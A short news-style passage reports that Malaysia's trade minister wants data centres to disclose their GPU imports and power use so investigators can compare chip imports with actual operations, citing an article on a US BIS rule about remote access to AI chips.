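Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, has said that data centres will have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Investigators could then compare what a company imported with what it was running, without relying on Nvidia or Washington for the numbers.
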